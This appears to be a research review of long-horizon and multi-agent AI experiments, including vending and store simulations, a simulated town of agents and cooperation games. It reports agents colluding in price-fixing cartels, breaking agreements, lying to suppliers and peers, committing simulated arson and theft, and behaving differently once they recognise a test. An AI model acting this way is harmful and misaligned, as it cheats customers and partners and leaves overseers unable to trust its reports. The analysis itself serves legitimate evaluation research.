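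Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times as much as Astra. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000. If it instead kept growing by the same percentage each month as it has since Gemini 3 Pro, it would take a little over one year. Ten months of results are too few to choose between the two forecasts. Success in the simulation may not carry over to real markets. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three newer models lost money on every business they started.

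### Price agreements in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and work together, but each has its own score. They face a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means undercutting the others' prices. Researchers would have learned little from such a contest with the models of early 2025, because even Sonnet's agents stopped selling after about 100 days on average.

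Cooperation among sellers comes at the expense of their customers, which makes the results harder to judge morally. An agent that refuses to fix prices may still be a reliable partner in other matters, and one that breaks a price agreement helps customers. The Arena is still a good test of whether agents keep agreements with one another.

Opus 4.6 organized its rivals into a cartel soon after its release in February 2026. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the agent congratulated itself that its coordination had worked. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs found no cases of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 also earned less.

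Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 initiated every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one case, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Despite these tactics, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals.

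Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the proportion of its emails that concerned coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so email volume can't fully explain the difference.

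In July, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

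Sizov (2026) describes what followed in *Claude Opus 5 Became "Ruthless" Running a Vending Machine*, a Ukrainian article based on the same report. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report the move, calling it competition rather than fraud, and later matched the price of $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalize or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never acted.

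Sol's price cut was almost certainly a deliberate defection, unlike the 15-ton catch in round 400 of the fishery. Sol had proposed the agreement and broke it as soon as the others accepted. Its later complaint shows that it still remembered the $2.15 floor, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the cut.

TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports 11 recorded breaches of agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These counts don't adjust for how many agreements each agent made, and an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, but the $11,182 it cites is the model's average from playing alone.

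Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four Arena games among these models and six solo runs of each. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and neither of its rivals colluded. Yet all three models lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than what it had really paid. Notes help an agent stay consistent over a year, but Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which kept that dishonest practice going.

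### The order to maximize profit

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make profit the agent's primary goal and state that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". An agent that undercuts a rival after promising not to is therefore arguably doing its job. This makes the Arena weaker evidence of a general willingness to break promises than a game whose instructions leave the goal open. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, by comparison, agents were told to maximize the group's revenue, and some models still withheld information.

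But models given the same goal behaved very differently:

| Model | Price agreements in the Arena | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Organized them | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Joined some | None found |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | None found |
| Fable 5 | Initiated all of them | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed one and undercut it | None found |
| Opus 5 | Took part in every game | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Rejected them | Yes |
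| GPT-6 Sol | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Yes |

The entry on Opus 5's lies comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which reports that the model made up competing supplier bids. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any model in the table. The order to make money therefore doesn't force a capable model to deceive, and the differences between models must come from something else, most likely training. The order may still matter a great deal. Every model had the same goal, so these comparisons can't show how often Opus 5 would have joined a cartel if Andon Labs had asked it to run an honest business. Researchers would have to test the same model with different instructions to find out.

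A second possible explanation is that the models recognized they were in a simulation. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was in one, and the philosopher Henry Shevlin told Sky News that today's models can tell fairly well when someone is testing them. In its reasoning, Fable 5 considered skipping a payment on the grounds that the customers were part of the simulation anyway.

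Yet Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement and noted that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If knowing that nobody would be hurt had removed all its scruples, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how harmful it is, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

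In the Arena, the excuse fits customers and suppliers, who exist only in the simulation, better than it fits rival agents, which each agent knows are other models. An agent that breaks a promise to a rival is therefore breaking it to another actual model, even though the money is imaginary. TechRepublic's caution that Opus 5 might behave differently in a live business applies to both kinds of partner.

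### Agents that stop acting

Other year-long tests show more of the old weaknesses. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents ran an online store for 365 simulated days, using product and demand data from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. They chose from 98,843 products, could offer 50 at a time and had a turn every 12 hours. Each order used cash immediately, but refunds and bad reviews came later, so agents had to trace complaints back to earlier decisions. The researchers tested eight models three times with each of two scaffolds, for 48 runs in total. ReAct was the simpler scaffold, and Hermes added tools for planning, memory and writing code.

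Three people with no experience of online selling finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best of the 16 setups, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, 27.3% of the human average. A program that followed a few fixed rules earned 24,480 yuan, more than six of the setups did.

Many agents gradually stopped running their stores. For each setup, Shi and colleagues found the least active 30-day period and measured the share of turns in which the agent used any tool. The share was 100% for people and ranged from 10.6% to 99.4% for the models. An agent running on Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, and did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. On day 282, an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max mistook day 285 for the end of the year and stopped filling empty places in its store. It discovered the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Claude Opus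 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and one of its stores shrank from 47 products to three.

These agents had false beliefs much like those of early 2025 agents, but the beliefs led them to neglect their businesses rather than make threats or email the FBI. Neglect is harder to notice, and in a cooperation experiment it could easily be mistaken for free riding. For example, if an agent in a simulated society stopped contributing to a common fund because it thought the run was almost over, its partners would see that it had stopped contributing but not the reason.

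Inactivity doesn't explain the whole earnings gap between models and people. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol used a tool in 99.4% of its turns even in its least active period, but earned less than a fifth of what people did. Qwen3.7-Max earned the most with Hermes, although it used a tool in only 22% of its turns in its least active period. People sold nearly five times as many orders as Qwen3.7-Max did with Hermes, at a lower profit margin, and moved to more expensive products as they gained money. Shi and colleagues treat the failure to revise a poor strategy as another loss of coherence, but weak business judgment is probably a better description of this part of the gap, because an agent can follow a poor strategy consistently.

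MerchantBench and Vending-Bench 2 conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the best result on each is about a quarter of a human baseline, although one baseline is an estimate and the other comes from three people. MerchantBench did not include the GPT-6 models. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra earned 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's best MerchantBench result by the same percentage, it would still reach only about 39% of the human average.

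The scaffold also made a large difference. Averaged over the eight models, agents finished with 53% more using Hermes than using ReAct. Qwen3.7-Max finished with nearly three times as much, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with Hermes. A better scaffold helps most models, but researchers can't assume it will help the one they have chosen.

### Remembering who cheated

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to reciprocity. Its agents ran a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 in starting capital. An agent could see only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad it had to fill in itself. Some clients offered attractive rewards but secretly increased the work after the agent had accepted a contract, so that it would probably miss the deadline and pay a penalty. Nothing identified these clients, so to avoid them an agent had to notice the pattern in its own failures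 and write down their names before the evidence left its context window.

When He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average. Seven finished with less than they started with. In two thirds of the runs, the model did not list clients to avoid in its scratchpad. Half the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than they would have by choosing at random, and those clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Scratchpad use was the best predictor of success, though this may simply be because stronger models take better notes.

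The lists may be missing either because the agent never saw the pattern, in which case it needs better judgment, or because it saw the pattern and failed to record it, in which case a scaffold that keeps a record of every client would help. He and colleagues published their results in April 2026, so the newest models may well do better. *CEO-Bench* (2026), published two months later, found that most leading models still struggled to avoid bankruptcy in a 500-day startup simulation.

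### Lies and memory errors

Even the newest models make small memory errors, and Andon Labs writes in its September post that models misremember prices all the time. In the best models, these errors no longer seem to make a whole run fail, but they still make it hard to tell a lie from a mistake. Andon Labs therefore calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. One Opus 5.5 agent paid its supplier $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier 13 steps later that it was paying $1.00. Andon Labs counted this as a lie because $1.00 was the discounted price the agent had asked for and failed to get.

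Cooperation researchers could apply the same rule to broken agreements. If an agent exceeds its quota while the agreement is still in its context window, that is much stronger evidence of defection than if the scaffold dropped the agreement 300 rounds earlier. The rule can err in both directions, because a model may overlook a figure that is in its window, or lie about a price that left the window long ago without revealing the lie in its reasoning. The rule also requires a record of what the agent could see at each decision, which a log of its actions and messages does not provide.

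## What happens when many agents run together for weeks

Sellers in the Arena can ignore one another and still make money. Agents that share laws, records and a limited supply of credits depend on one another much more, so one agent's error can affect the whole group. In the p^(NT) model, a group is coherent only while every member is. A group could stay coherent longer than that if members repair one another's errors, but it may also settle on a false belief, or on an outcome none of its members wanted, even though each member acts sensibly on what it knows.

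### Five towns for fifteen days

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of Emergence World, a town of ten agents, for 15 days each. Every town had the same ten roles and the same tools and rules, and each agent started with three credits. Only the language model differed. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements every few days and winning their peers' votes. At every turn, the scaffold shows an agent its energy, credit balance and memories. Agents can also propose adding an article to the town's constitution, creating a new agent or removing an existing one. A proposal passes with the support of 70% of all agents, including the proposer, so in a town of ten it needs six votes besides the proposer's.

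| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes cast | Share in favor | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number | 55–85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Large number | Near 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few | 55–85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | – | 0 |

The crime totals, which cover punches, thefts and arson, come from a post that Akkil and colleagues wrote for their company, Emergence AI. The totals are inexact. The paper's breakdown for the mixed town adds up to 237 violations, not 352, and it attributes 28 fires to one agent in one part of the text and 56 in another. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the differences between towns.

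The 98% approval rate in the Claude town suggests that the agents approved almost anything, although they had instructions not to. But the rate may overstate how much they agreed. A proposal passed as soon as it had the six votes required, and the agents cast only 5.7 votes per proposal, so those who would have voted against may often have arrived too late. Akkil and colleagues also count the new articles without measuring whether the agents obeyed them, and obedience matters more for a society's coherence than the number of laws it passes.

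### Starvation, stories and violence

The GPT-5-mini agents all died within a week because they did too little to stay alive. Every prompt included the agent's energy level and a warning that it would die at zero, so they can't simply have forgotten the danger. Their inaction counts as a breakdown if they once knew how to survive. But at least three of them visited fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings, so they may never have learned how, in which case they lacked the skill from the start. Akkil and colleagues label the outcome "dysfunction without governance", although their definition of that label requires an intact population.

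All ten Gemini agents survived, so they managed their energy and credits well enough. Yet Akkil and colleagues describe a "shared hallucination", because the agents kept up elaborate common stories that had no basis in the town's records. This is the researchers' own interpretation of the logs. If it is right, a society of agents can lose touch with the facts for two weeks without any member dying, and a count of survivors would not show it. Individual claims can be hard to classify. In their audit, the researchers found agents boasting of feats such as rewriting the credit ledger, which no tool allows, and those agents may have believed their claims or been bluffing.

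Violence is easier to attribute to the agents' dispositions. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which hit back within a minute. These agents knew whom they were attacking and why. But punches can't kill in Emergence World, where agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. Crime could still have killed agents by keeping them from recharging, since they need credits to recharge and must do it at home, and a fire closes a building for four hours. The agents may also have neglected to recharge while they fought.

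One case from the Grok town points to neglect. An agent called Mira announced that its energy was at 0% and begged for a single credit while holding about 15, and it never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception. If the energy figure was true, "breakdown" is a better description, because an agent trying to survive would have spent its own credits. The researchers have released the logs, so others could check how many of the agents that died had credits left.

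The Grok agents also ran on a version of the model that does not reason before it answers, which may have made them vulnerable to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Having many punches in their history may have made the agents more likely to punch again, though nobody has tested this in Emergence World.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, so a researcher who counted only crimes would have rated it the most trustworthy town. In 18 messages, agents claimed to have no credits and asked for one credit, although the ledger showed that they had some. The scaffold displays the balance at every turn, so these claims probably meet Andon Labs' test for a lie. The messages came from only a few episodes, because an agent often sent the same plea to several others.

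Some of the violence followed from the instructions. Agents had to keep up their influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it also noted that physical violence was a crime. The "conflict mediator" agent's job was to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. Every town had the same instructions, so they don't explain why the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and the Claude agents none. But they make the totals a poor guide to how any of these models would behave under ordinary instructions.

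### Different models in one town

The mixed town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's actions broke the rules there and among its own kind:

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

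The researchers suggest that law-abiding neighbors restrained the Grok agents. Another explanation is that the Grok agents had less retaliation to respond to, since Anchor, which had hit back quickly in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town and committed only three violations there. The three Grok agents also filled only three of the ten roles, so which roles they had may account for part of the drop.

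All three of the Claude agents' violations came from one agent, Kade, in a single episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora, listed the fires and stole credits from it twice. Kade was keeping track of events, since it retaliated against the right agent for a real offense, so its violations are evidence about its disposition rather than about lost coherence.

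Kade's clean record in the Claude town is weak evidence of a real change in behavior. At Kade's rate in the mixed town (three violations in 4,122 actions), an agent would have about a one-in-four chance of committing no violations in the 1,826 actions Kade took in the Claude town. The other nine agents there also had clean records, which makes a real change more likely. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbors. Their figures support this, but Gemini still broke the rules most often in both settings and Claude least often.

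The mixed town's crime count leveled off. The paper also suggests that the town may have developed some restraint, but the company's post offers a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

As the population shrank, the agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town-hall administrator, a separate language model that carries out successful proposals, marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome protocol and a letter for Lux. The audit lists a reference to Lux as misinformation, but an official record supported the agents' belief. Better memory would not have helped, because the false information came from the environment.

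The researchers ran each setup several times and saw the same broad pattern with different numbers, but the results for each town come from one run that they considered representative. The most orderly town ran on Sonnet 4.6, while the other three models came from cheaper lines, so the comparison can't separate disposition from ability. Emergence AI built the platform, ran the study and chose the labels, and it uses the results to argue for formally verified safety systems. An independent rerun with stronger models would address most of these concerns, but nobody appears to have published one by December 2026.

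### The AI Village since April 2025

The AI Village provides evidence across model generations. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a shared chat, and the organizers regularly set new goals, such as raising money for charity. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports 27 agents working eight hours a day.

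Many early failures faded quickly. Tekofsky recalls in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and imagined that it had a phone or a budget. GPT-5.2 had done neither by the end of the year. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent days convinced it was trapped when it was misclicking, while Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks. GPT-4o kept falling asleep and GPT-4.1 kept looping, but GPT-5.4 has neither problem, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

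These are mostly failures of single agents, and they fit the view that coherence limits are transient. But part of the improvement comes from the organizers, who removed o3 after it had spent months spreading false information and changed the agents' guidance when things went wrong.

False beliefs that spread through the group have been more persistent. In 2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the belief that it existed spread to all the other agents because they readily agreed. They lost more than eight hours to it. Kozobarich describes a similar failure in a later game, in which a secret die roll decided which agents would sabotage the group's work that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped record of the announcement, but other agents still began to doubt the evidence,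 and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information.

Memory also causes problems. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a shorter version. Kozobarich observes that agents often keep their conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them in this process. For example, Gemini 3.1 noted some discussion threads to avoid because agents there were talking in circles. When it condensed its memory, the note became a theory that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". The agents also write long guides and histories for one another, but seldom read them.

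The best recent models seem to handle long runs better. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes the memory file of an agent that had consolidated its memory 427 times by November 5. The file still contained a clear record of the agent's goal, which dated from July 6, and a reminder to consult its archives instead of rebuilding them.

New failures have appeared as old ones faded. GPT-5.4 kept itself busy by repeatedly searching the Village's history. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* reports that 57% of GPT-5.5's actions were pauses. During the 2026 fundraiser, agents promoted the cause mostly to other AI agents and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 a year earlier. The drop is a poor measure of ability, because viewers had given most of the earlier total and could no longer join the chat. But an agent that spends weeks on work that doesn't serve its goal is not coherent, even if it remembers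 everything.

The Village shows that such things can happen, but not how often, because it has only one instance of each model and its goals, membership and working hours keep changing. Tekofsky warns that the same agent might behave differently if its memory held a different history.

### The figure of 73 interactions

Neither project measures how soon a group usually begins to degrade. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, gives figures for this, but from a simulation framework rather than observed agents. The simulation covered 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, with agents modeled on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 simulated interactions, and task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%.

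Rath combines 12 measures into a stability index, including how similar an agent's answers to equivalent requests are and how many messages it takes to hand over a task. An index of 1 means perfect stability, and the median time until it falls below 0.85 is 73 interactions. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions, and a quarter of the cases had fallen below 0.85 by about interaction 52, so the median may depend partly on the window size.

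A more basic problem is that the simulation's design determines how fast its agents drift. Statistical significance doesn't help, because any difference built into a simulation will be significant if the simulation is large enough. Rath's paper is also easy to misread as a study of real systems. Its abstract describes the work as simulation and theory, but its limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months.

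The index is still a useful list of things to record during a long run. The paper also suggests hypotheses to test, for instance that coordination holds up for about 200 interactions and then declines sharply. It can't support a forecast that a real group will last 73 interactions, or a claim that its three proposed remedies would remove 81.5% of the drift.

### Outcomes that depend on group size

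A group can also reach a result that its members did not favor, even when none of them loses track of anything. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its last five meetings. The rules don't require the whole group to agree on a word, but almost every group does.

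The researchers measured how likely each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, was to choose either word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated groups from those probabilities. Unlike Rath's simulation, this one takes the agents' behavior from measurements of real models, and the researchers checked it against direct runs.

A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

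Size matters because luck averages out. In a small group, a word that happens to get ahead early soon fills everyone's short memory and wins. In a very large group, chance plays almost no part, and the shares of agents with each possible memory follow the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. In most cases, the equation leads to full agreement on one of the two words. If only one agreement is stable, a large group always reaches it. If both are stable, the starting point decides, and because all the agents start with empty memories, large groups of the same model keep reaching the same result.

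Flint and colleagues call the gap between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", which does not imply a conflict with human values. The models are now old, and choosing a word is much simpler than sharing a fishery, so the exact group sizes will not carry over. But if researchers use better models to run a hundred agents instead of ten, the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to memory or to any individual's disposition. The effect does not come from agents making mistakes, so better memory would not necessarily remove it.

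### Whether agents repair one another's errors

The strongest recent models do catch one another's mistakes. While the Village's agents were organizing an event in San Francisco, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a wrong street address before it reached every flyer, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. GPT-5.5 repeatedly caught other agents' outdated numbers and questioned data that Gemini might have guessed. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model errs mostly when recalling from memory and corrects itself by rereading the source, a habit that other agents have partly adopted. At least some of these accounts are summaries by a language model and may contain errors.

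How much repair helps depends on whether agents overlook the same things. Suppose one agent in a group of ten makes a slip, and each of the other nine has a one-in-five chance of noticing it in time to undo it. If they notice independently, all nine miss it only 13% of the time (0.8^9), and a group that had an even chance of lasting 69 rounds without repair has an even chance of lasting about 516 with it. If they all notice or all miss it together, they miss it 80% of the time, and repair extends the 69 rounds to only about 87.

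Copies of one model often act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

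Agents that know different things may fail to combine their knowledge. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, but the facts that only one agent knew were enough to make the other option the right choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than chance.

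Anthropic's results support the claim that coordination lags behind individual skill, which is weaker than its conclusion that coordination does not arise naturally from individual intelligence or alignment. The gap between the group and the single agent was more than 60 percentage points for most models but about 15 for Mythos 5. In another test, newer Claude models were better at identifying which of their sources was lying, which would have helped the agents that believed in o3's contact list.

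Agents can improve on one measure of coordination while still doing poorly on another. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and the groups merged few of them. Groups of Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because the agents hardly touched one another's files. Only groups of Sonnet 5 merged a high share of their changes while also sharing much of the code. Members of a society can likewise avoid conflict because they have stopped dealing with one another, and a researcher who judged a cooperation experiment by counting disputes would see that as success.

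Mixing models should make their errors less alike, but it also lets weaker agents hold back stronger ones. Claude Fable 5's memory file includes a daily task of reminding Claude Opus 3, an older model stuck in a loop of five-minute pauses, to resume work. The reminders had not ended the loop. Tekofsky found that strong agents in the Village sometimes lost hours because of weaker agents' false claims. In a few experiments in 2025, a single agent working on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group.

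## How cooperation changes from one model generation to the next

Researchers who wait for better models may hope for findings that stay true for longer, as well as agents that stay coherent for longer. This assumes that models' willingness to cooperate is stabilizing, so that a result about this year's models will roughly hold for next year's. Short games can test this assumption, because a model with all ten rounds in its prompt has little to forget. If cooperation in these games still changes a lot between releases, lost coherence is unlikely to be the cause, and better coherence will not stop the changes.

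### Twenty-five models in short games

The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds. In every round, the prompt listed the payoffs, the full history and the total number of rounds, and gave the options neutral names such as J and F. Judging by the sample prompt, these models were not told to earn as much as they could, unlike the agents in Vending-Bench 2.

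Ten of the games test cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The others include a shared resource that collapses if the players take too much, and a restaurant bill that the diners split equally whatever they order. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover all ten games, according to the paper's supplement, although its main figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. The models differed much less in other kinds of game. In coordination games, for example, their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, so a test of strategic skill would have revealed little about how much their cooperation differs.

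Affonso reports opposite trends at two developers. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a 33-fold drop, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But OpenAI's Nano models are smaller than its Mini models, so the first comparison mixes a change of generation with a change of size. Sorting the same figures into lines of similar models gives a less tidy picture:

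| Line of models | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| GPT Mini | 50.3% (4o), 38.5% (4.1), 6.3% (5) |
| GPT Nano | 15.1% (4.1), 1.5% (5) |
| Larger GPT models | 53.7% (4.1), 23.0% (5.3), 48.4% (5.4) |
| Gemini Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Gemini Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

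Cooperation fell by a factor of eight in OpenAI's Mini line and ten in its Nano line. In OpenAI's larger models, it fell by more than half, then recovered most of that loss in GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models improved steadily, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The larger models played only 56 to 90 cooperation trials each, but the resulting margins of error, roughly 6 to 10 points, are too small to explain these swings.

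The paper also warns, mistakenly, that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Defection rose from about 50% to about 94%, which is a little less than double but still a difference any partner would notice.

A more serious problem is that the models did not all face the same partners. Sixteen mostly small models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, while the nine larger ones played only scripted opponents, once per game. Many of the scripts reward cooperation, which a partner like GPT-5 Nano does not. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. As a result, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If Haiku had met the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each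 kind of move as it actually did, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, closing almost half of the 32-point gap between the two. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because partners' moves are partly a response to the model's own.

A fairer comparison counts only rounds that follow a partner's cooperation. The gaps are still very large, with Opus 4.6 cooperating in 93% of such rounds, Haiku 4.5 in 69% and GPT-5 Mini in 11%. Every rise and fall in the table keeps its direction on this measure, so the generational changes are real, although the headline figures exaggerate some of them. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini were almost level, at 67% and 63%, so nearly all of the Mini line's decline came with GPT-5 Mini.

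### The last round

The models knew when each game would end. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a player who cares only about points should defect there. Both players can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow it fully, and typically cooperate in 10–20% of final rounds.

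Affonso found three patterns among the models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth and final round (57%) as in the ninth (56%). Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, since their reasoning still mentions fairness in the last round, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction to these choices.

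The patterns are specific to releases more than to developers. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5% in the last round, much as Gemini 3 Pro's did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 61% to 32%, but Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 59%. The two Sonnets have almost the same average rate, so averages alone would hide this difference. A study of whether agents exploit their partners at the end of a deal would have reached different conclusions depending on which version it used.

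In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two generations of models play the same 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The partners differed in their reputation, in how generously they played and in the facial expressions they showed after each round. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o behaved in the last round much as they had in earlier rounds. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 diverged in the last round, when some kept cooperating and others systematically defected.

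The newer models did improve at the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. In De Melo and colleagues' tests, they cooperated almost every time, but the older models did not, which suggests that some of the older models' defections in other games were mistakes about the payoffs. In Affonso's data, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a partner's defection (22%) than after its cooperation (14%), which fits no known strategy and may also reflect such mistakes. Newer models therefore give cleaner evidence of disposition, because fewer of their choices come from mistakes about the game.

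### One model, different rates

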